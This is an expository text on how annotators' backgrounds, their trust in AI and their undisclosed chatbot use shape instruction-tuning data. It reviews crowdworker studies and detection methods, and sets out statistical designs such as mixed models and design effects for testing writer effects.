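Annotators' attitudes to AI are most likely to matter when they check or revise a model's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as an AI's reading of it. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves to control which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

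Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who were less favourable to AI rejected more of its figures and were more accurate overall, mainly because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures. The link between attitude and accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Because nobody can assign attitudes at random, some other trait could still explain the link.

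More than half of the participants have no attitude score because they weren't given the survey. Only 1,230 of the people who took it completed the later task, so Beck and colleagues recruited the rest separately. The participants who weren't surveyed performed much like those who were favourable to AI, which suggests that a project hiring from the same platform would mostly get annotators who trust AI's suggestions too readily.

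Whether sceptics are more accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *u* the share of wrong suggestions that an annotator accepts, and *o* the share of correct ones that she rejects. Her overall error rate is then

$$e \times u + (1 - e) \times o$$

In the scored tables, the share of wrong suggestions, *e*, was 4/7, or about 57%. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 25% of correct ones, while an enthusiast accepts 45% and rejects 15%. With these invented rates and the experiment's mix of suggestions, the sceptic gets 28% of the tables wrong and the enthusiast 32%. If only 10% of the suggestions were wrong, the sceptic's error rate would be about 26% and the enthusiast's 18%. A developer with an accurate model therefore shouldn't assume that sceptics will make fewer mistakes than enthusiasts.

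Subject knowledge also mattered. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Participants were checking numbers, so we can only infer how the results apply to instruction data. A writer who trusts AI may leave more mistakes in an answer a model drafted, but her trust might make no difference to an answer she writes from scratch.

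### The case for and against experienced writers

The POLLUX team chose its experts partly for their familiarity with language models. According to Martynov and colleagues, the experts also had to know the basics of fine-tuning, and ideally had helped build a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. People with this experience are more likely to know what a model can do and to realise that it will learn the careless phrases in an answer along with the facts.

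Experience also helped the POLLUX experts see how predictable models are. Before the main work began, they compared 720 texts that 20 models wrote for 36 prompts. A single text could seem creative, but when the prompt asked for a tense conversation between romantic partners, one model after another described rain outside the window and whitened knuckles. The experts concluded that annotators should see these texts before they started scoring, so that they wouldn't mistake a cliché for an original idea. This suggests that a developer can give annotators some LLM experience through training instead of hiring for it.

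Pęzik and colleagues, who built the Polish instruction data for PLLuM, raise the opposite concern. They describe a problem in which people who write instructions have to learn the style of model answers, which they regard as a new register. A project that hires linguists for their idiomatic Polish loses some of the benefit if they learn to write like a chatbot. PLLuM's annotators also gained experience during the project, because they wrote some of their examples by talking to early versions of its models and correcting the replies. An annotator's answers to a hiring survey may therefore understate her experience by the time she writes later dialogues.

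Imitating chatbots may have another drawback. A base model trained on a lot of chatbot text may already assign high probability to "Certainly!" and a list of tips, and high-probability words add little to the loss. An answer in that style would then teach the model less about how to write than an equally good answer in a style less common in its training data.

Prompts from experienced users can also misrepresent what the public wants. WildChat's contributors reached its free chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even WildChat users who were active on ten days or fewer devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing. The corresponding figures for Copilot were 5.1% and 3.5%. WildChat's overall mix of subjects was also closer to that of Copilot's heavy users (a divergence of 0.19, where 0 means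 identical) than to that of Copilot's light users (0.28). POLLUX took its task types from WildChat, so they may lean toward the interests of enthusiasts.

No experiment described here settles the disagreement, because none varied the LLM experience of instruction-data writers and then trained a model on each group's work. PLLuM trained models but didn't compare its writers by experience, and the studies of AI-text detection and emissions figures only compared annotators. If experienced writers do imitate chatbots, supervised fine-tuning would pass the imitation on to the model like any other habit.

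Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have reason to recruit different people for different jobs. Prompts are probably better when they come from a mix of people, including some who have hardly used a chatbot. Answer writers benefit from knowing how fine-tuning works, which is fairly easy to teach, but fluency in a chatbot's style may be a drawback for them. Reviewers need that fluency more than writers do, since they have to notice when an answer sounds like a model.

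## When writers use language models to do the writing

An answer can sound like a chatbot because a chatbot wrote it. Suppose a developer hires a pharmacist to answer the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" If the developer gives her a model's draft to correct, that is allowed drafting. If she writes the answer herself, has a chatbot tidy the grammar and reports this when she submits it, that is disclosed help. If she pastes the prompt into a chatbot and submits the reply as her own, that is undisclosed use.

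The effect on a dataset labelled "human-written" depends on whether the developer allowed writers to use a model and whether they disclosed it. If the developer let experts edit a model's drafts, the label is wrong, but the developer knows this and can call the answers "expert-edited" instead. If a pharmacist supplies the facts and discloses that a chatbot provided some of the wording, anyone studying the dataset can leave that answer out. If pharmacists submit a chatbot's text as their own, neither the developer nor a later researcher knows which answers to discard.

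Undisclosed chatbot use also distorts comparisons between groups of writers. When the same chatbot writes an equal share of each group's answers, the measured difference shrinks by that share, much as it does with borrowed accounts. If one group uses chatbots more than the other, a difference can appear where none exists. Suppose pharmacists and nurses both average 100 tokens per answer unaided, and the chatbot averages 200. If it writes 40% of the pharmacists' answers and 10% of the nurses', the averages become 140 and 110, and a researcher might conclude that pharmacists give fuller answers.

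### Crowdworkers in 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of undisclosed language model use on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid workers a dollar each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The instructions didn't mention chatbots.

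Because the researchers borrowed the task from a 2019 study, they had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to distinguish these from 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. In tests, the classifier was right 99% of the time, or 97% for abstracts it hadn't seen in training. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

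They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It gave 21 of them (46%) a probability above 50% of being synthetic, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used a model comes from these two thresholds. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wider than that range, running from 20% to 45% for the 98% threshold and from 31% to 61% for the 50% threshold.

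Keystroke logs provided a separate check. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labeled all five summaries human-written. Workers pasted some text into the other 41. Pasting alone proves little, because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of those as machine-written even at the strict threshold.

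*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger follow-up, run that July on Prolific, a platform that many academics use. The team first gave the same task to 168 people without mentioning chatbots. Three ways of adding up the classifier's results gave estimates of model use between 33% and 35%. The team then randomly assigned 720 people to nine groups to test whether requests and obstacles would reduce model use. The table gives the estimated share of summaries that a model wrote.

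| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use one's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Explicit ban on AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Explicitly banning language models and making them harder to use nearly halved their use. A polite request alone had no clear effect. However, disabling copying and pasting means researchers lose the paste record that could have helped them identify writers who still use a model.

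Many people who had used a model did not admit it when asked afterwards, even though the team promised not to penalize them. Thirty-one people had finished impossibly fast or had pasted text with blank lines characteristic of ChatGPT's website, but only 11 of them admitted using a model. Another 31 people who had shown neither sign also admitted it.

Model use was also uneven across the pool. People who often used tools like ChatGPT in daily life were an estimated 18.7 percentage points more likely to use one for the task. Each additional year of age lowered that probability by 0.18 points, so a 20-year age difference would matter much less than a difference in habits. If pharmacists in a pool use chatbots more than nurses do, the false difference in the example above is a realistic risk.

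The summaries that the classifier flagged were better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the key terms describing a study's participants, treatment and results, compared with 31.2% for the others. Flagged summaries of the same abstract were also more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues measured similarity by the longest series of words that appeared in both summaries in the same order, and flagged summaries scored 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the rest.

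Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, an explicit ban on AI reduced the retention of key terms by 6.2%. The researchers conclude that preventing model use may conflict with getting good work. However, the ban also changes who is in this group, because people who would otherwise have used ChatGPT now write unaided and may be weaker or less willing summarizers. Without a ban, some of the summaries judged human may have had help that the classifier missed. So the result doesn't show that the same person writes worse when told not to use a model. It was also the only significant effect among the eight tested on this group.

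### What researchers notice now

Both experiments are more than three years old, and using a chatbot has since become easier and more common. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly specialists in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred had collected free text from crowdworkers, 38 of them to train models. Forty-four of the hundred had observed model-written answers in their data.

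The 44% is the share of researchers who had observed model use, not the share of answers written by models or of workers who used one. A researcher who found one suspicious answer in a thousand counts the same as one who found 400. Some of the other 56% may have missed model-written text, and some of the 44% may have mistaken human writing for a model's. People worried about the problem were also more likely to take part in the survey. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had observed model use, perhaps because they had run more studies.

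The 44 relied mostly on their own judgment and on timing.

| Sign of model use | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Style that resembled AI writing | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Close similarity between different workers' answers | 14 |
| Leftover formatting marks | 14 |
| Resemblance to known model output | 13 |
| Workers' own disclosure | 9 |
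| Automated detectors | 5 |

Formatting marks are fairly clear evidence that a writer used a model, since few people type them into a plain text box. Style is much less reliable, except for the rare reader who can consistently recognise model text. Fast completion suggests little effort, so a project may have reason to reject a hurried answer even without knowing whether the worker used a model.

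The small number using detectors is understandable. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written answers but also flags 5% of human ones, and that a model wrote 100 out of 1,000 answers. It will flag 90 of the model's answers and 45 of the 900 human ones, so a third of the flagged answers will be human-written. The 2023 classifier had the advantage that older human answers to the same task were available and one chatbot was dominant. A developer that commissions answers to new prompts has no earlier human answers for comparison and can't know which of many models a writer might have used.

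Researchers also handled suspect data differently. Of the 44, 25 excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, and 11 set it aside for separate analysis; some did more than one of these. Six kept it without special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action against workers. If several of these researchers had published training sets, "human-written" would have meant something different in each.

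Of the 44, 41 had anticipated model use before collecting data, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Warnings were the most common precaution, although Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give some workers the idea of using a model.

They recommend restricting model use when differences between people matter to the research, which would include any study of how writers' backgrounds affect a dataset. For factual tasks, they suggest that projects could allow some help if the projects give examples of permitted uses and have workers report which tool they used, what it did and how much they relied on it. The dataset's documentation can then include those answers. Of the 120 researchers who answered a question about acceptable use, 14 said it was never acceptable and 22 accepted it for editing or grammar. Nine of the 155 researchers had used generative AI to fill in parts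 of the survey, which its instructions hadn't forbidden.

### Hired experts

The evidence about hired experts comes from individual cases. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, the account relies on three contractors and concerns a workforce of thousands who assessed users' prompts and chatbots' replies. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

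These people were evaluating text, so the case doesn't directly concern instruction data. It does show that contractors sometimes use models when the rules forbid it, as the retail expert with the shrinking time target did. But a few dismissals aren't enough to estimate how common this is, because the number of dismissals also depends on how strictly the rules are enforced.

Experts may be less tempted than crowdworkers to have a chatbot write for them, because they earn more and have more to lose, but they may also be harder to catch. A pharmacist can remove a chatbot's obvious mistakes before submitting its answer, and a reviewer without her training can't easily tell whether she wrote what remains. The ban on Grammarly creates a problem for people writing in a second language, who may know their subject well and need help only with grammar. If they comply, the dataset keeps more of their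 own English, including its errors.

### A score for contaminated data

A developer can check whether workers contribute anything that a model couldn't, rather than examining the style of each answer. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a score for this that doesn't require the correct answers. They designed it for classification labels and preference data, where a worker submits only a choice, so there is no prose to examine.

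The score needs workers' answers to many similar questions, with at least two people answering each. It also needs a model's answers to the same questions, or to a sample of them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Group the questions by the model's answer. If the task is to label comments as toxic, one group contains the comments that the model called toxic and the other contains the rest.
2. Within each group, find which pairs of answers two workers give to the same question more often than chance would predict. These pairs count as agreement.
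3. Give a worker a point when her answer agrees with a random colleague's answer to the same question. Subtract a point when it agrees with that colleague's answer to a different question from the same group.
4. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups according to their share of the questions.

For a worker *i*, the expected score is

$$S_i = \sum_k P(Z=k)\,\Big(E[T_k(x_{iq}, x_{jq})] - E[T_k(x_{iq}, x_{jq'})]\Big)$$

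where *Z* is the model's answer, *k* is one of its possible values, and *E* means the average over questions and colleagues. The worker's answer to question *q* is *x*<sub>iq</sub>, and her colleague *j*'s answers to that question and to a different one are *x*<sub>jq</sub> and *x*<sub>jq′</sub>. *T*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the pair counts as agreement in that group and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model labels 100 comments toxic, but careful workers consider only 60 of them toxic. Two careful workers agree on 90% of the comments. Their answers on two different comments would match by chance 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so each worker scores 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38 for this group. A worker who copies the model answers "toxic" every time. She matches a careful colleague 60% of the time, whether they are judging the same comment or different ones, so she scores zero.

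The method's strongest guarantee covers workers who cheat in elaborate ways, such as by blending their own answer with a model's. It holds only if, after accounting for the developer's model answers, the cheaters' model answers have almost nothing else in common with one another or with the truth. This assumption failed in tests with five models, where even separate answers from the same model still had something in common.

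A weaker assumption is enough for ordinary cheating, in which people answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. Careful workers' answers must have more in common with one another than model answers have with careful workers' answers or with other model answers, again after accounting for the developer's sample. This generally held when the developer and the cheaters used the same model, except in preference data for which GPT-4 supplied all the model answers.

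Zhang and colleagues tested the score by replacing some workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters, some of whom copied a model while others guessed. The table covers the tests in which the copied answers came from GPT-4. It gives the probability that a real worker outranks a cheater, where 0.5 is chance. The third column gives results for a similar score that leaves out the model's answers, and the last column gives results for an older method that estimates each worker's error rate.

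| Data | New score | Without the model's answers | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Offensive comments | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Toxic comments | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Preferences between answers | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The new score helped much more with preferences than with labels for comments. But when cheaters copied the weaker GPT-3.5 on the preference data, the older method did better, scoring 0.96 against 0.91 for the new one. The experiment also treats all the original workers as honest, though some may have cheated.

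To extend the method to long text, the researchers had GPT-4 convert peer reviews of 500 scientific papers into lists of 19 numbers. Each number recorded whether the review praised, criticised or ignored one aspect of the paper, such as its novelty. They then removed from each list the component in the direction of the list for a model-written review, and compared what was left. This distinguished human reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the full lists did. However, the method's mathematical guarantees don't apply to this extension, which the researchers call a preliminary step.

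This comparison would be difficult to apply to instruction data because most instruction-tuning datasets have only one answer per prompt. A developer could audit several writers by giving them the same 50 prompts, but the comparison would consider only the judgments in their answers. A pharmacist who wrote an answer and had a chatbot reword every sentence could still score well, but supervised fine-tuning would teach the model the chatbot's wording.

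The score also treats workers as interchangeable. In a pool of American pharmacists, a Kenyan pharmacist whose honest answers reflect different practice would agree with her colleagues less often and might look like a cheater. Using the score to remove people could therefore reduce the variety that the developer recruited them to provide.

### Experts who edit a model's draft

Developers can avoid much of the work of detecting model use by supplying the drafts themselves. For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) used ten open models to draft responses to 2,187 prompts from No Robots, the human-written instruction dataset. They paid 25 experienced editors, all native English speakers, about $20 an hour to revise the drafts. The editors checked facts where necessary, removed invented claims, improved the style and proofread. Two lead editors checked every submission. The finished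 set leaves out the best and worst drafts, because editors skipped those that needed no changes or far too many.

The instructions recommended changing 20% to 40% of each draft, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Some said that rewriting a whole passage worked better than repairing it, but the core content usually stayed the same. An editor might therefore have reworded an entire answer whose points a model had chosen.

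The drafts still influenced the length of the edited answers. The original human answers averaged 153 tokens, the drafts 216 and the edited versions 184, so editing removed about half the extra length. For summaries, the averages were 74, 143 and 98. If the training loss were summed over all tokens, the longer edited answers would count for more than answers people wrote from scratch.

Beemo is a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, and the detectors' results also indicate how close the edited answers are to human writing. Binoculars, one of the best detectors, ranked a draft as more machine-like than a human answer 83.9% of the time. For edited answers, this fell to 61.2% (chance is 50%). Another detector, which uses the probabilities a language model assigns to the words, fell only from 87.8% to 78.0%. It distinguished edited answers from drafts 68.7% of the time, so by this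 measure the edited answers were still closer to the drafts than to human writing.

Having a model do the editing made less difference. After GPT-4o revised the drafts, Binoculars still distinguished them from human answers 78.2% of the time. Asking a second model to make the text sound human is evidently not enough to give it a human style.

### Better answers or narrower ones

The argument for having experts edit a model's draft is that they can spend their time on what it gets wrong. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mental health professionals who gave feedback on crowdworkers' replies in emotional support conversations. The professionals wrote feedback from scratch for ten conversations and revised GPT-4's drafts for another ten.

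Quality ratings averaged 3.54 out of 5 for feedback the experts wrote themselves and 3.96 for the drafts they revised. When raters compared feedback on the same reply, they preferred the revised draft in 61.1% of cases and the experts' own feedback in 19.3%, with no clear preference in the rest. In revising, experts often added a second goal for the conversation or made a suggested question more open-ended. Chaszczewicz and colleagues think the drafts meant the experts didn't have to write everything and could concentrate on the important parts.

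These results come from only two experts rating each other's work, after the team excluded a third whose feedback had received low ratings. They are direct evidence about how to make instruction data, because the team then produced feedback for 400 conversations this way and used it to fine-tune Llama 2. But the team didn't train another version on feedback that experts had written alone, so the results don't show how the method affects the trained model.

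The case against editing is that many answers may begin from similar drafts. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that the classifier flagged were much more alike than the others, though nobody measured how much careful editing would have reduced the similarity. Beemo's editors had to work on points that a model had already chosen. People checking AI-generated figures often accepted errors they lacked the knowledge to notice. A pharmacist correcting a draft will probably remove a wrong dose, but she may be less likely to add the question she always asks her customers, because nothing in the draft reminds her of it.

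A dataset can have higher ratings and less variety at the same time. If ten experts each turned the same good draft into an answer that scores 4 out of 5, the dataset would contain roughly the same answer ten times. Raters who see one or two answers at a time wouldn't notice. To measure the loss of variety, a project could have the same experts write some answers alone and edit drafts for others, then compare how much the experts' answers differ from one another in each case.

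Whether experts should edit a model's answers or write their own first depends on why the developer hired them. If the developer mainly wants accurate and complete answers to common questions, editing is probably a good use of their time. If it wants regional usage, professional habits or knowledge that models lack, experts should write first. They could then check a model's answer for anything they left out, though neither of these projects tested that order.

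## How to test whether a writer's background explains the data

If nurses write all the medical prompts in a dataset and lawyers write all the legal ones, a difference between the two sets could come from the writers or from the subjects. Profession and topic are confounded, meaning they change together, so researchers can't separate their effects, even by hiring a thousand more nurses to write medical prompts.

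Confounding can also arise by accident. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of labels for hateful and offensive language. In one, Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently from others to slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Posts with many of these features had happened to reach more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues treat the pattern as an artefact of how the posts were distributed among annotators.

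### Giving different writers the same prompts

In a crossed design, writers with different backgrounds answer the same prompts. For example, 20 nurses and 20 people without medical training could each answer the same 100 prompts, some about burns and medicines and others about train tickets and wedding speeches. The choice of topics then couldn't explain a difference between the two groups' answers. Both groups also need the same guidelines, pay, deadlines and reviewers, because differences in these could affect the answers too.

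It is harder to test whether background explains the prompts people write, because writers also choose the topic. A project can instead give every writer the same situation and let them phrase the request, much as Reusens and colleagues gave native and non-native speakers the same target answer.

The analysis needs a number for each answer, such as its length or a score from a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote it. A mixed model then splits that number into parts. For writer *j*'s answer to prompt *i*,

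$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + \gamma_{g(j)} + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *a* is the effect of the item (here, the prompt), *γ* is the effect of the writer's group, *b* is the writer's own departure from her group, and *e* is the residual, which covers everything else. Suppose answers average 100 tokens. An answer about burns might be 30 tokens longer because the treatment has several steps, 15 shorter because nurses are brief, 20 shorter because this nurse is brief even for a nurse, and 8 longer for no known reason. It would then have 103 tokens.

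The model is called mixed because it estimates a fixed value for each group but treats the prompts and writers as random samples from larger populations. That suits a developer who wants to know about nurses in general, not just these 20. Nurses might write differently from other people about burns but not about train tickets, so the model should let the group difference vary with the topic.

The residual mixes a writer's own way of handling a particular prompt with temporary effects such as tiredness, and a developer may want to tell them apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates an annotator's stable tendencies from errors due to passing circumstances such as fatigue or noise. A project can measure these temporary errors directly by giving each writer a few of the same prompts again some weeks later.

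*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) breaks down the variation in three annotators' ratings of emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Of the variation due to random factors, 29.1% came from differences between annotators, 22.9% from individual annotators' reactions to particular items, 7.3% from the items themselves and 32.6% from the residual. When the models are also included, annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation and the choice of model for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three annotators, but it ranked first when the first annotator was left out and last when the third was left out. If the three had been a nurse, a lawyer and a teacher, a researcher could not have told whether their professions explained the differences, because each profession would have had only one annotator.

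### How much independent evidence a dataset contains

Two answers by the same writer tend to be more alike than two answers by different writers, so the second adds less information. The design effect measures the loss. If each writer contributes *m* answers and the correlation between two answers by the same writer is *ρ*, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would estimate an average equally well. In a crossed design, *ρ* is the correlation that remains after the model removes prompt effects.

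If *ρ* is 0.2 for the 40 writers with 100 answers each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 4,000 answers carry about as much information as 192 independent ones. Doubling the number of answers per writer would raise this only to 196, whereas doubling the number of writers would raise it to 385. No matter how many answers each person writes, 40 writers cannot provide more information than 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 independent answers.

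This makes it easy to find a difference between groups that isn't there. Suppose the nurses' answers are 10 tokens shorter on average, and answer length has a standard deviation of 60 tokens after removing the prompts' effects. An analyst who treats all 4,000 answers as independent gets a standard error of 1.9 tokens for the difference, so 10 tokens looks like overwhelming evidence. The correct standard error is about 8.7 tokens, so two groups of 20 people chosen at random would often differ by that much.

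The example assumes that everyone writes the same amount, which real annotators seldom do. The effective number of writers corrects for unequal shares. If *s*ⱼ is writer *j*'s share of the dataset, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The effective number of writers is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the dataset. For 50 writers with equal shares, it is 50. If one of them writes 40% of the dataset and the other 49 split the rest equally, the squared shares sum to 0.16 + 0.007 = 0.167, and the effective number is about 6. A dataset labeled "written by 50 nurses" would then depend heavily on one nurse.

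Published datasets can be nearly as uneven. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* reports the shares of the top five writers in each of two question-answering benchmarks. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 people, the top five wrote 24%, 7.8%, 7.3%, 7.1% and 6.6%. Even if the other 79 had contributed equally, the effective number of writers would be only about 12. The same calculation gives about 10 for CommonsenseQA, which has 132 writers.

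### POPQUORN, with and without the annotators

A reanalysis of POPQUORN shows how much the term for individual writers matters. Pei and Jurgens built this dataset in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* from 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, recruited to match the United States population in sex, age and race. Different people did each of the four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite e-mails were, answering questions about a passage, and rewriting e-mails to make them more polite.

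Pei and Jurgens found many differences between groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants. People with degrees rated e-mails as slightly less polite than people with only a high school education. Those with graduate degrees also scored 0.06 higher on the reading questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistical models behind these findings had a term for the item but none for the individual annotator.

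When Maurer and colleagues reran the offensiveness analysis with that term added, no demographic difference remained statistically significant. The estimates barely changed, but their standard errors grew by a factor of roughly 3.6. For example, the gap between Black and Asian participants was still 0.19 points, while its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160 and its *p*-value from 0.00004 to 0.24.

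The design effect accounts for this. Standard errors grow with its square root, so a factor of 3.6 corresponds to a design effect of about 13. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, which implies a correlation of about 0.24 between ratings by the same annotator, close to the 0.2 in the invented example. The 13,036 ratings were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones for comparing groups of people.

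The groups may still differ. The corrected 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian participants runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a difference of half a point. If the true gap is 0.19, a study would need roughly 1,500 annotators, instead of 262, to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few instruction-tuning projects hire that many writers.

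Some differences remained in a larger analysis by Maurer and colleagues, but they depended on the text. Older annotators' ratings rose with the number of hateful words in a comment, while younger annotators' ratings changed less. For another dataset, the researchers randomly split the annotators into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who finds that nurses write differently should therefore check the result with a second group of nurses.

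These results all concern classification labels. POPQUORN's rewriting task is much closer to instruction data, since 257 people wrote 2,346 new e-mails, on average 26% longer than the originals. But Pei and Jurgens's regressions cover only the other three tasks, so they don't test whether background changed how people rewrote an e-mail. Each e-mail also had only 1.6 rewrites on average, which leaves few chances to compare how different people rewrote the same e-mail.

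### Four people explaining the same answers

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a crossed design with written text. In one dataset, four annotators read the same pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. In a second dataset, four annotators scored how closely sentences matched in meaning and explained their scores.

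To check that the annotators' styles really differed, the team used a permutation test, which shuffled the names among the four explanations of each item 5,000 times. Shuffling preserves the subject matter but removes any link to a particular person. Differences between annotators in features such as length, negation and quotation were much larger with the real names than with shuffled ones.

A single explanation was still weak evidence of who wrote it. On the first dataset, after the team removed much of the items' content from the numerical representation of each text, a classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average representation of 50 texts by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A writer's habits can therefore be detectable across a dataset even if a reviewer would never notice them in one answer.

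Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned small language models on each annotator's work separately. These models imitated the annotator better than models that were only prompted with examples of the annotator's work or a description of their habits. This is direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning passes on an individual's way of explaining an answer, though the explanations are a narrow kind of instruction data.

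Four writers are too few to show a difference between groups. To test for one, a researcher has to shuffle the group labels among the writers, keeping each writer's answers together. If two of the four were nurses, there would be only six ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two groups' labels always gives a difference of the same size, so at least two of the six assignments would match the real difference, and the *p*-value could never fall below one third. With five nurses and five others, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.008.

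### Testing on writers the model hasn't seen

A held-out-writer test checks whether a model trained on some people's examples works equally well on other people's. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) ran this test on BERT, a small model by today's standards. The researchers chose five writers who had each contributed little, trained the model on everyone else's examples, and tested it on those five people's. They then compared its accuracy with that of a model trained and tested on a random split of the same size.

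On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for the unseen writers in all five trials, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it was lower in only about half the trials. The individual figures are imprecise because a group of five minor writers provides few test questions.

Accuracy could also fall because the unseen writers wrote harder questions. To check this, the researchers took the writers with the most examples, one at a time, and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of each writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, a few examples shouldn't help much. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, but it rose quickly on the two question-answering benchmarks, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been missing something about the way each person wrote those questions.

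The test shows that writers matter but not why. A developer could extend it to groups of instruction writers by training two models. The first model's training data leaves out five nurses but keeps the other nurses. The second model's data leaves out every nurse and adds enough other writers to keep the amount of data the same. Both models then predict the five nurses' answers to prompts that neither has seen. If the second model's loss is clearly higher, the other nurses' work helped predict these five nurses' answers, as it would if nurses shared a professional style. If the losses are equal, knowing that the writers are nurses adds little to knowing who they are as individuals. Repeating this with different sets of five would show how much the result depends on the choice of people.

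### Individuals and demographic groups

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a related test on 147,297 labels by 2,614 annotators in the United States. The labels came from five datasets about intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

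Demographic information improved the predictions when the texts were new but the model had already seen the annotators. Each annotator's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave no further benefit. For annotators the model had never seen, demographic information made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognise individuals. If a pool contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those four traits identify her as surely as an ID number would. They compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who shared a common one. Gains were largest for annotators with unique combinations and there was no consistent gain for the others, so the model had mostly learned how particular people rated.

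The same thing could happen with instruction data that labels each answer with its writer's background. If the only Kenyan pharmacist in a pool prefers long answers, a model trained with the labels might learn that Kenyan pharmacists do. But the experiment didn't include profession or LLM experience, which may predict written answers better than age or race predicts a rating. Orlikowski and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped more than IDs, so the finding may depend on the data and the type of model.

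Other evidence also suggests that broad categories explain little. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variation in ten sets of labels came from annotators' recorded traits, which always included demographics and sometimes attitudes or behaviour. The share ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings it was 2.9%, while the comments themselves accounted for about 29%. The same method can evidently detect a strong effect of background, since it found that such traits explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

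More detailed background information may explain more of the variation. For *iNews* (2025), a dataset of people's emotional reactions to news, researchers collected an extensive profile of each reader. The news content alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted, and adding the profiles raised this to 28.6%. A model that instead used each reader's identity reached 31.7%. The profiles therefore captured most of what identity did, but a detailed enough profile fits only one person, so the model may be using it partly as an ID. Researchers would have to test the model on new readers to find out.

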